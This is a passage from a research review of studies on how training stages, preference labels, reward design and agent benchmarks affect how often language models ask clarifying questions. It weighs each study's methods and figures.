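*How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Jung, Mun and colleagues, compared base and tuned versions of three model families on Reddit posts. These models were larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones that Shaikh and colleagues followed through tuning, which wrote replies mostly in emotional support chats. In OLMo 2 13B and Qwen3-30B, the base model asked for information or confirmation more often than the tuned versions did, but in Llama 4 Maverick, the tuned version asked more often.

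### Posts, comments and types of question

The requests were 3,564 posts from 2024 on r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for everyday questions. The 38,205 comments under them served as the human responses. Jung and colleagues took all 1,782 posts that had multiple comments containing questions, then added the same number of posts that had no such comments. Because of this selection, the human figures don't show how often Reddit users normally reply with questions.

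The posts were not chosen for ambiguity. In one, the poster asks why some people eat straight from the container instead of using a plate, which is a clear question. Without labels for ambiguous and clear posts, there is no way to calculate an ask rate or a needless-ask rate from the study.

The researchers sorted the questions by social purpose, using a scheme that linguists developed for spoken conversation:

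| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Request for information | "Are you busy tonight?" |
| Request for confirmation | "So you're coming tomorrow night." |
| Initiation of repair | "He went where?" |
| Assessment | "Isn't it beautiful out today?" |
| Suggestion, offer or request | "Did you want some?" |
| Rhetorical question | "Everything comes out in the wash, doesn't it?" |
| Thinking out loud | "Now where are my keys." |

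An eighth category, "other", includes challenges to what the poster said.

A clarifying question could belong to any of the first three types. Repair is the closest match, but it was too rare to analyse, at below 1% for people and for every model. Requests for information and requests for confirmation include many questions that don't clarify anything. When someone asked whether to get pizza or Wingstop, a commenter replied, "Doesn't domino's have wings too?" The paper classes this as a request for confirmation. The models' requests for information often came at the end of a long answer and offered more on the same topic, as in "Would you like to know more about...?"

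Some requests for information asked what the poster meant. Jung and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for differences between human and model questions. One feature it found, asking for clarification or disambiguation of a term, appeared in about half of the requests for information and was no more common in people's questions than in models'. The analysis pooled questions from all the models, so it doesn't show whether tuning changed that share.

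OpenAI's o3 extracted and classified the questions, guided by three worked examples. On 136 questions, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.78, which is good for eight categories. But the check included only four questions from each combination of model and prompt, too few to tell whether o3 was less accurate on the base models.

### Four prompts

The "naive" prompt contained only the post's title and body, so it tested whether the model would ask questions on its own. A second prompt told the model to feel free to ask questions if necessary. A third listed the question types and suggested using one if needed, and a fourth told the model to write a casual comment as a Reddit user.

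The second prompt raised requests for information to as much as 85.1 percentage points above the human level. None of the three longer prompts consistently brought the models' mix of question types closer to people's. The paper doesn't say which prompt it used to compare training stages, but it was probably the naive one, which it also used for its chart of every version.

### Two families down, one up

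The table shows which versions scored higher for each type of question. Apart from the one marked otherwise, the differences are statistically significant.

| Type | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen3-30B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information or confirmation | Base | Base | Tuned |
| Suggestion, offer or request | Base | Tuned | Tuned |
| Rhetorical question | No significant difference | Tuned | Tuned |

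Llama 4 asked more questions after tuning, so tuning does not always suppress them. It may usually do so, but three families are too few to establish that. Jung and colleagues conclude that current tuning methods seem to constrain questions rather than diversify them, which fits OLMo much better than Llama. Some of Llama's increase could be offers to elaborate, so it may not have helped users.

The scoring method also makes the result for Qwen uncertain. Each response has a total weight of one, divided equally among its questions. A response with one request for information adds a full point to that type, but if the response also includes a rhetorical question, the request adds only half a point. Tuned Qwen asked more rhetorical questions and made more suggestions than its base model, so its score for requests could fall even if it made the same number of requests. This can't easily explain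 the result for OLMo, whose tuned versions didn't score higher on any type in the table.

OLMo is also the only family with a version saved after SFT. Its base model asked for information and confirmation more often than the SFT version or the finished one did, so the decline had at least begun before preference tuning. In the Llama 7B models that Shaikh and colleagues tested, clarifications fell most during SFT, although by only a few turns.

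After SFT, OLMo's finished version went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards responses that pass an automatic check, such as having the right answer to a maths problem. Any change after SFT could therefore come from either stage. The developer has released the DPO version, which *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists among its models, but Jung and colleagues did not test it. For Llama, they had only the base and finished versions. For Qwen, they had a third version, A3B, which appears to be another finished chat model rather than an SFT checkpoint.

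### How to prompt a base model fairly

A chat model receives a request inside a template that marks the user's turn and its own, and it responds to a Reddit post as an assistant. A base model has no such template, and a natural continuation of a Reddit post is a comment. Reddit comments contain plenty of questions, such as "Who cares?" or "Why?", so a base model that writes one may be imitating a commenter rather than asking about something unclear in the post. The base and tuned models therefore differ in role as well as training, and the change of role could explain part of the decline in OLMo and Qwen.

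Base models can imitate assistants too. The paper prints a response from a model labelled only "OLMO", which may be the base model. The response begins with "Assistant:", lists reasons for eating from the container, and ends by asking whether any of them resonate with the user. The prompt mentioned a "User Query" and invited questions. Some base models have also been trained on instructions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a later family from the same developer, was trained on instruction data before SFT began.

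*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) makes a base model act more like an assistant by putting the request in a simple template, or by adding a general instruction and a few example exchanges. If none of the examples contains a clarifying question, the model will probably ask fewer. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that base models prompted this way did much worse than tuned models on the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because the examples had only one turn. This matters for clarifying questions because they help only on a later turn.

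Another approach is to word the prompt differently for each kind of model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question. This suits both kinds of model, but the prompt then changes along with the training.

Researchers also have to decide where a base model's response ends. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), three base models answered the question and then kept inventing new questions and answers until they reached the length limit. Counting every question in the output would include the invented ones. Jung and colleagues told o3 to extract only questions addressed to the poster, which should exclude many of them.

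A better test would give every version the same transcript with a user and an assistant, try several wordings, and stop each response at the end of the assistant's first turn. If the base model still asked more questions under every wording, the prompt would be unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing an SFT model with its DPO version is easier because both can use the same chat template.

Even then, the stages can differ in their starting model and data as well as their training method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares OLMo 2 7B at four stages, warns that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one training objective. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that SFT for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B starts from a model already fine-tuned to reason step by step. The DPO stage then adds multi-turn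 conversations and preferences from a GPT model.

### Abstention at each training stage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 with versions taken after each stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, which applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. It measured abstention recall, which is how often a model avoided a definite answer on questions that called for abstention.

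Abstaining includes asking a clarifying question but is much broader. Suppose a dog's owner states the prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model abstains if it asks for the weight or says it can't answer without it. If a question is ambiguous, answering each reading also counts as abstaining. Abstention could therefore become more common while clarifying questions became rarer.

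Average recall across the benchmark's 20 datasets was:

| Version | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 49% |
| After SFT | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

DPO raised recall by ten percentage points at both model sizes, which is evidence against the idea that preference tuning discourages every sign of uncertainty. But the Tülu training data includes the training portion of one of the benchmark's datasets, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar questions.

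The pattern was different for "underspecified context", where information that should accompany the question is missing, as in a maths problem without its figures. Recall on these questions fell sharply at SFT and was lower after all the tuning than before it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained too few such prompts, which resembles Kuhn and colleagues' explanation for the lack of clarifying questions. The benchmark has a separate category for questions whose intent is unclear, such as those where the country isn't specified. These are closer to AmbigQA, and Kirichenko and colleagues don't single them out as an exception to the general improvement.

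The same doubt about base models applies to the drop at SFT. Only the tuned versions received a chat template. The language model that judged abstention was 88% accurate when checked against human labels, but all the responses in that check came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. If a base model went off topic without answering, the judge might have counted that as abstaining.

Other evidence on preference tuning is less favourable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares four open recipes. In all four, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between SFT and preference tuning, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. An overconfident model might see less need to ask, but this result doesn't measure how often models ask clarifying questions.

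Preference tuning can also make a model ask more often, depending on which responses are preferred. *It Depends* (2025), a study of unclear references, used DPO on a small set in which roughly a fifth of the preferred responses were clarifications. The model then clarified and hedged more often on a separate test. SFT can have a similar effect. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), further fine-tuning made a Llama and a Qwen model more than ten percentage points better at choosing whether to answer or ask.

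### Rewards for correct answers

RLVR lowered average recall slightly in the Tülu models. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a much larger effect when they trained two base and two instruction-tuned models on maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, so guessing can never score worse than declining if every training problem has an answer. After training, all four models were less likely to decline unanswerable questions, by more than 80% in some cases.

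The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of unanswerable word problems after this training, compared with 1% after the standard version. But the reward required the exact words "I don't know", so a model that asked for the missing number would have received no reward.

Finished reasoning models sometimes ask clarifying questions without being told to. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave five of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, maths problems with no other text. The models asked a question about 19–34% of the problems that lacked a necessary fact and 0–4% of the complete ones. The rates for incomplete problems are far higher than those on AmbigQA, perhaps because a missing number is easier to notice than a name shared by two people.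 When the prompt told the models to ask if they needed information, they did so on about half of the incomplete problems.

Huang and colleagues did not test earlier versions of the five models, so the effect of reasoning training on their ask rates is unknown. In separate fine-tuning experiments, they found that training on examples with long reasoning could weaken a model's ability to ask for missing information.

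## Preference labels given after one turn and after two

Comparing versions of a model can show when in training it began to ask less, but not why. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang and colleagues suspected that preference labelling was the cause and tested a remedy, which was to let the conversation run for one more exchange before assigning a label. Models trained on these labels gave better answers and asked more questions. However, they did not test whether ordinary labels make models ask less.

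### One question labelled both ways

The paper's example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered about soccer, naming Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema. Gemini answered about American football, naming Joe Burrow. Neither answer mentioned the other sport.

Suppose an annotator giving a single-turn label sees only two responses, "Joe Burrow" and "Do you mean American football or soccer?" If she had American football in mind, she will probably choose "Joe Burrow", because the clarifying question doesn't yet give her the answer she wanted. An annotator who was thinking of soccer might prefer the clarifying question to "Joe Burrow", but she would probably prefer "Cristiano Ronaldo" to the clarifying question.

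With a double-turn label, each annotator replies to the question, sees the model's next response, and only then judges. Zhang and colleagues score a first response by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted:

score of a clarifying question = (1/k) Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

score of a direct answer = (1/k) Σ EM(ŷ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer that user i wants, ŷᵢ is the model's answer after that user's reply, and ŷ is the one direct answer that everyone gets. EM (exact match) is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if not. With one user who wants Burrow and one who wants Ronaldo, the scores might be:

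| First response | First user gets | Second user gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joe Burrow" | Burrow | Burrow | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean American football or soccer?" | Burrow | Ronaldo | 1 |
| "Do you mean this year or over a whole career?" | Burrow | Burrow | 0.5 |

The question about the sport is now preferred to the direct answer, but the question about the period isn't, because ties go to the direct answer. The direct answer would also be preferred to the question about the sport if the model couldn't give accurate figures for soccer players' earnings, since asking would then help nobody.

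### Training on each kind of label

For this experiment, the researchers took questions with recorded answers and simulated one user for each answer, rather than having human annotators label responses. They trained three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and avoided the instruction-tuned versions because those had already been trained on the data.

GPT-4 wrote the clarifying questions used in SFT for 8,000 requests, each given with a list of possible answers. Half of the lists came from AmbigQA's workers and half from varied answers generated by Llama 2. For a request about where in Greece the Olympic Games took place, GPT-4 asked whether the user meant the ancient or the modern Games.

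For DPO, each fine-tuned model then wrote six candidate questions for each of about 64,600 requests from NQ-Open, the larger collection of Google questions that AmbigQA draws on. For single-turn labels, the researchers ranked the candidates with Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a public reward model trained on about 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. For double-turn labels, one model played the user, another gave the final answer, and the researchers ranked the candidates by the score described above. A second double-turn method ranked the candidates by how probable the right answers became after the user's reply.

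The test set had 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, and GPT-4 simulated the users. The metric was F1 between the model's answers and the recorded ones. When the model asked a clarifying question, its answer counted only if it was right for the user who had replied to that question.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
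| SFT, always asks | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO on single-turn labels, always asks | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO on double-turn labels (probability of answers), always asks | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| DPO on double-turn labels (correct answers), always asks | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The best double-turn labels beat the single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Single-turn labels helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models.

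Some of the advantage may come from access to the right answers rather than the extra turn. The best labels ranked questions by almost the same criterion as the test, and on the same kind of request, while Starling had learned general preferences and had no access to the recorded answers. The other double-turn method also took the next turn into account, yet it did worse than Starling on Llama 2.

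Asking also helped on clear questions. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly and 38.3 when it had double-turn training and asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even to a clear request. But the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to want, so their replies could contain hints. The researchers counted replies that included the answer as failures, but this doesn't remove subtler clues. In one training example, the request asks whether the Red Army or the White Army won, and GPT-4 asks whether the user means the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. The reply "specific battle" is paired with the answer "the White Army". A real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give such a helpful reply.

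### Whether single-turn labels lowered the ask rate

The models in the table either always or never asked clarifying questions, so the labels couldn't change how often they asked. Starling ranked clarifying questions only against one another, not against direct answers.

In a separate experiment, the models could choose whether to ask a clarifying question or answer directly. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on both kinds of response, then applied DPO with double-turn labels that compared six questions and one direct answer. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the published share of questions asked and the accuracy against AmbigQA's labels.

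| Model | Asks after SFT (all requests) | Asks after DPO (all requests) | Ask rate after DPO | Needless-ask rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

All three models asked more clarifying questions after preference tuning. But the researchers trained no model on single-turn labels that compared clarifying questions with direct answers, so the study can't show whether such labels would have lowered the ask rate, raised it or left it unchanged.

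The models asked about clear requests almost as often as about ambiguous ones. Llama 2's decisions agreed with AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a baseline that asked equally often but at random. The paper reports an improvement of about 3% in deciding when to ask, but it uses a different measure, which counts answering directly as right only if the request is clear and the model's answer would be correct. On that measure, Llama 2 scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choice, 57.7% for a separately trained classifier, and 60.1% for an instruction-tuned Llama 2 prompted to reason about ambiguity. The classifier matched AmbigQA's labels more often than Llama 2 did, at 59.0%, but its decisions led to slightly worse answers.

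The training data may explain this pattern. Only about 10% of the NQ-Open training requests have more than one recorded answer, so most had just one simulated user. With one user, a clarifying question can beat a direct answer only when the direct answer is wrong. The labels would then mostly have taught the models to ask when they were likely to make a mistake, rather than when a request had two readings.

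### Why the remedy doesn't establish the cause

Double-turn labels reward clarifying questions that lead to good answers, so they could make models ask more often whether such questions were rare because of the SFT examples, the pre-training text or something else. The three models also started as base models, so ordinary preference tuning had not reduced how often they asked. Their low rates after SFT partly reflect the researchers' mixture of examples, since only about three in ten contained a clarifying question, by the published counts.

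The study also gives no evidence that human raters dislike clarifying questions. Simulated users supplied the double-turn labels, and Starling learned from AI feedback.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) make a similar conjecture about single-turn annotation and suggest other ways it could go wrong. An annotator usually didn't write the request, so she can only guess what its author wanted. She may prefer a long response that covers many possibilities, because she doesn't have to rely on it the way a user would. Developers may also collect too many well-specified requests, which give annotators little reason to value a clarifying question.

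Their evidence describes GPT-4's behavior but not what caused it. They used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it labeled 142 of them (24%) as missing critical information, including "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." GPT-4 asked clarifying questions more often as requests became vaguer, but it still answered most of the vaguest ones directly.

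Herlihy and colleagues then simulated users who each had up to four requirements for a film. After the first message, the user revealed a requirement only when GPT-4 asked about it. When the user had stated at most one requirement in the first message, recommendations met more of the requirements if GPT-4 asked a few questions first than if it recommended films immediately. Immediate recommendations were also longer than the questions, so asking didn't necessarily give the user more to read. Prompting GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information changed its behaviour little. Instructing it to ask about important missing factors made it ask much more, often with more than three questions at once when the request was very vague.

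In their conclusion, Herlihy and colleagues say they explain how the problem stems from annotation, but elsewhere they call this a conjecture, and the experiments don't test it. They didn't have annotators compare questions with answers, and they tested only the finished GPT-4. The film experiment supports a narrower point, that judging only the first response can undervalue a question. It also assumes that users are willing to answer and know what they want.

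### How raters and reward models score questions

A researcher could measure the suspected bias directly by pairing a good clarifying question with a good direct answer, for both ambiguous and clear requests, and recording which one raters choose. The closest available evidence comes from the analysis of HH-RLHF by Movva and colleagues, in which raters tended to prefer direct advice, and from the count of questions in UltraFeedback, but neither separates ambiguous requests from clear ones.

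Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair answer the request, the labels cannot show whether annotators would have preferred a clarifying question.

Instructions to raters could also affect the labels. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference judgements, tell raters to penalise answers that are too short and lack important information. A rater who applied this literally would mark down most clarifying questions, though she might reasonably decide that the rule covers only answers.

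Annotators can prefer a direct answer even when it is poor. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the responses they compare, includes a request for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The rejected response asked whether the user wanted something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The chosen one suggested mayonnaise and mustard, and added that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. One pair cannot show how common such choices are, and the rejected response was as much a suggestion as a question.

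Raters might also dislike questions because they dislike uncertainty in general. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues analysed judgements of real conversations and found that people clearly disliked responses in which a model admitted its limits. A clarifying question also admits that the model can't yet answer, but it lets the user supply what is missing, so raters may judge it differently.

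Work on reward models allows a more controlled test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest which behaviour led a reward model to score one response above another. To check a suggestion, they had another model add that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion was right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

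One study found that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B favours responses that answer plainly, immediately and without digressions. It also seems to reward assertive wording that adds no substance. Both tendencies would probably put a clarifying question at a disadvantage. However, the model also favoured answers with precise statements of uncertainty, so it doesn't penalise every sign of doubt. The study's method isn't very reliable for single explanations, because only 43–45% of the trained explainer's suggestions for this reward model passed both checks. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how the score changes when a clarifying question replaces an answer.

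### Rewarding questions that help

Several recent methods reward clarifying questions directly instead of relying on raters to value them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present one, CIGAsk, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* They trained Qwen2.5 models on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and text. A typical ambiguous request is for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019.

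They first fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 conversations built around clarifying questions, then used reinforcement learning with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The simulated user's instructions barred it from giving away figures. The reward had three parts:

- The answer reward was the overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one.
- The information reward measured how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model estimated the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward was 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms. If a reply raised the probability from 20% to 60%, the reward would be 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.
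- The ambiguity bonus was +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and −0.3 for failing to. Asking about a clear request also cost 0.3, while answering it directly earned no bonus.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 PACIFIC questions were:

| Version | Ask rate | Needless-ask rate | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training, prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
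| After SFT | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With information reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

After SFT, the model never asked, even though it had been trained on conversations with clarifying questions and was prompted to clarify ambiguous requests. A lack of examples is therefore not the only possible reason for a model to ask too few questions. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the ask rate slightly, and the ambiguity bonus had by far the largest effect. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.45 with only the answer reward to 1.78 with the full method, so the model became better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones as well as more likely to ask.

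It still asked many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, and if the test set has the same share, the model asked roughly 270 useful questions and 430 needless ones. The rewards may have encouraged this. Asking rather than not asking changes the bonus by 0.6 when the request is ambiguous but by only 0.3 when it is clear, and a reply to a needless question can still earn the information reward. But the same method led Gemma 2 9B to ask for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the method doesn't always produce many needless questions.

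The habit of asking clarifying questions did not carry over well to other kinds of request. The trained Qwen model had the same choice of actions on 500 NQ-Open questions and asked for clarification on 9.4% of them. Li and colleagues consider this suitably conservative, but more than half of NQ-Open's questions are ambiguous by AmbigQA's labels, so the model probably missed most of the ambiguous ones.

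Other methods assign different rewards and penalties for asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses requests with details removed and a list of the missing details. The model loses 2.0 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses every item on the list. It gains 0.8 for asking about at least one item and 1.0 for covering them all. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model under different stated penalties for asking. Before training, the prompted model asked too many questions on AmbigQA. After training, it answered directly more often and asked more about ambiguous requests than clear ones.

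The quality of the user's replies also affects what a model learns. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's ask rate hardly changed, at 85.6%, but it fell to 46.2% with a 3-billion-parameter version. In a hand check of eight conversations, the larger Qwen model's replies fitted the intended meaning every time, while the smaller one's did so once. For example, when asked which period it meant, the smaller one replied "2018; 2019".

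## Agent tasks with missing details: recent models

An agent that guesses a missing detail may spend dozens of steps on the wrong task, so asking a clarifying question often helps an agent more than it helps a chatbot. But asking also interrupts the user, who probably handed over the task so they could do something else. Two benchmarks from 2026, LHAW and AM-Bench, remove details from tasks that agents can otherwise do and record whether the agents ask for them. The agents run on finished models that have gone through several kinds of training, and neither study includes a base model. The results therefore show how often recent models fail to ask, but not which stage of training is responsible.

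### How LHAW removes details

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three collections. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can repair real code, and MCP-Atlas tests whether they can use a variety of outside tools. A language model identified the separate pieces of information in each task's instructions. It rated how badly the task would fail without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it, then deleted one or two pieces.

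In a payroll task, for example, the full instructions tell the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version names the same files and the spreadsheet to create, but leaves out the calculation. An agent might still infer this step, because the spreadsheet needs a column called "Total Earnings".

The researchers ran agents on the shortened tasks to see which deletions mattered. They called a task "outcome-critical" if every run failed, "divergent" if results varied and some runs succeeded, and "benign" if the agent reliably filled in the missing detail. They also dropped cases where the deletion had only created a different task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

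The agent asked questions by calling a tool named "ask_user", and GPT-4.1 replied as a simulated user who had the full instructions. Each call counted as one question, even if the message contained several. The system prompt said that the task might be missing critical information and told the agent to use the tool to ask for it. LHAW therefore doesn't measure how often agents ask without being told to, and its ask rates are probably higher than they would be without that instruction.

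### How often the agents asked

In the table below, a model succeeds at a task if at least one of its three attempts does.

| Tasks | Model | Published ask rate | Success with full instructions | Success with details missing | Success with details missing and a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 47.0% | 78.0% |
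| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 100% | 46.0% | 72.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44.0% | 65.0% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% |
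| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 53.8% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88.0% | 69.0% | 91.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 93.3% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 72.0% |

Some of the published ask rates are probably too high. The paper defines them as the share of attempts in which the agent used the tool, but it also reports the number of attempts with questions, apparently for MCP-Atlas. Dividing those numbers by the 300 attempts per model gives 93% for GPT-5.2, 63% for Opus 4.5, 56% for Sonnet 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44% for Gemini 3 Flash. The higher published rates may be the share of tasks on which the model asked in at least one of its three attempts. The rates for TheAgentCompany may have the same problem, since another table lists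 GPT-5.2's rate as 73%.

Even by the lower figures, most of these models asked questions in about half or more of their MCP-Atlas attempts. With the answers, success on the outcome-critical tasks rose from 8–14% to 52–76%. The number of questions mattered less. GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480 questions and Sonnet 4.5 asked 186, but success rose by 32 percentage points for both.

Answers helped less in TheAgentCompany, where many tasks are hard even with full instructions. Agents seldom completed any of its tasks, so the researchers chose 13 on which agents made reasonable partial progress.

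In SWE-Bench Pro, three of the four models rarely asked, and one of them never did, despite the system prompt. An agent repairing code can often find a missing detail by reading the code. Without asking, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the tasks labelled outcome-critical and the two Gemini models solved 26% and 39%, so the missing detail wasn't always essential. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. But without a user, it had failed all the outcome-critical tasks and solved all the others, which suggests that the researchers used GPT-5.2's runs to assign the labels. It might have solved some of the failed tasks on a second try without asking, so part of its improvement could be luck.

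### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would ask fewer questions if asking seemed more disruptive to the user. They added one of three notes to the system prompt for the MCP-Atlas tasks. One described a user waiting in a live session to answer questions, another described a user who was doing other work but was available, and the third described a very busy user who should not be disturbed.

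| Note about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Questions per attempt | Average share of each task's checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 0.62 | 62.6% |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 0.89 | 64.9% |
| Working but available | 241 | 0.80 | 63.1% |
| Very busy | 124 | 0.41 | 56.0% |

Without a user to ask, the agent passed 39.3% of the checks. The paper gives the number of questions asked under each note, but not the ask rate, meaning the share of attempts with at least one question. If attempts with questions averaged 1.11 questions under every note, as they did with no note, the ask rate was about 56% with no note, 80% with a note that the user was waiting, and 37% with a note that the user was busy.

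The agent also took the task into account. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical tasks when the user was waiting, and 0.22 on benign tasks when the user was busy. Because the notes changed how often Sonnet 4.5 asked, at least part of its reluctance depends on what it is told about the user. Training could still determine how often it asks when it is told nothing about the user.

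However, the notes varied the agent's instructions as well as the burden a question would place on the user. The first told the agent not to guess, the second told it to ask if it lacked necessary information, and the third told it to interrupt only if it would otherwise make a factual mistake. Sonnet 4.5 may have followed these instructions without weighing the user's time against the value of an answer. A cleaner test would tell the agent only that the user is busy and let it decide whether to ask.

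Models also differ in how they respond to instructions to ask questions. In experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, text-davinci-002 asked for clarification on only a tenth of ambiguous questions, even when its prompt described a bot that does so. In LHAW, Gemini 3 Flash never asked for missing details in SWE-Bench Pro, although all the models had been told to.

How the prompt organised the agent's work had less effect. On TheAgentCompany tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 68–73% of attempts under three common prompting methods and in 80% when it had to write a plan before acting.

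### AM-Bench: no tool for asking and no reply

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing spontaneous asking. It gave agents no tool for contacting the user, so they had to ask in an ordinary message, and nobody answered. The task requests printed in the paper don't invite questions. It also tested newer models than LHAW did: DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3.

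The researchers adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and producing sales reports, and made six altered versions of each. Each version leaves out or makes ambiguous the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. GPT-5.5 read the records and marked any run in which the agent explicitly asked for information or permission that the task required, not counting optional offers of further help. The researchers then checked its labels.

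Because nobody replied, Huang and colleagues had to estimate how much an answer would have helped. For a run in which the agent asked, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and software on the complete task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate on the complete task. A run in which the agent asked and then failed counts as two-thirds of a success if the agent succeeded in two of three runs with complete instructions. The estimate assumes that the user would supply every missing detail and that the agent would then do as well as if it had started with complete instructions.

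| Version of the task | Runs with a question | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The estimates with answers are much lower mainly because the agents asked so rarely.

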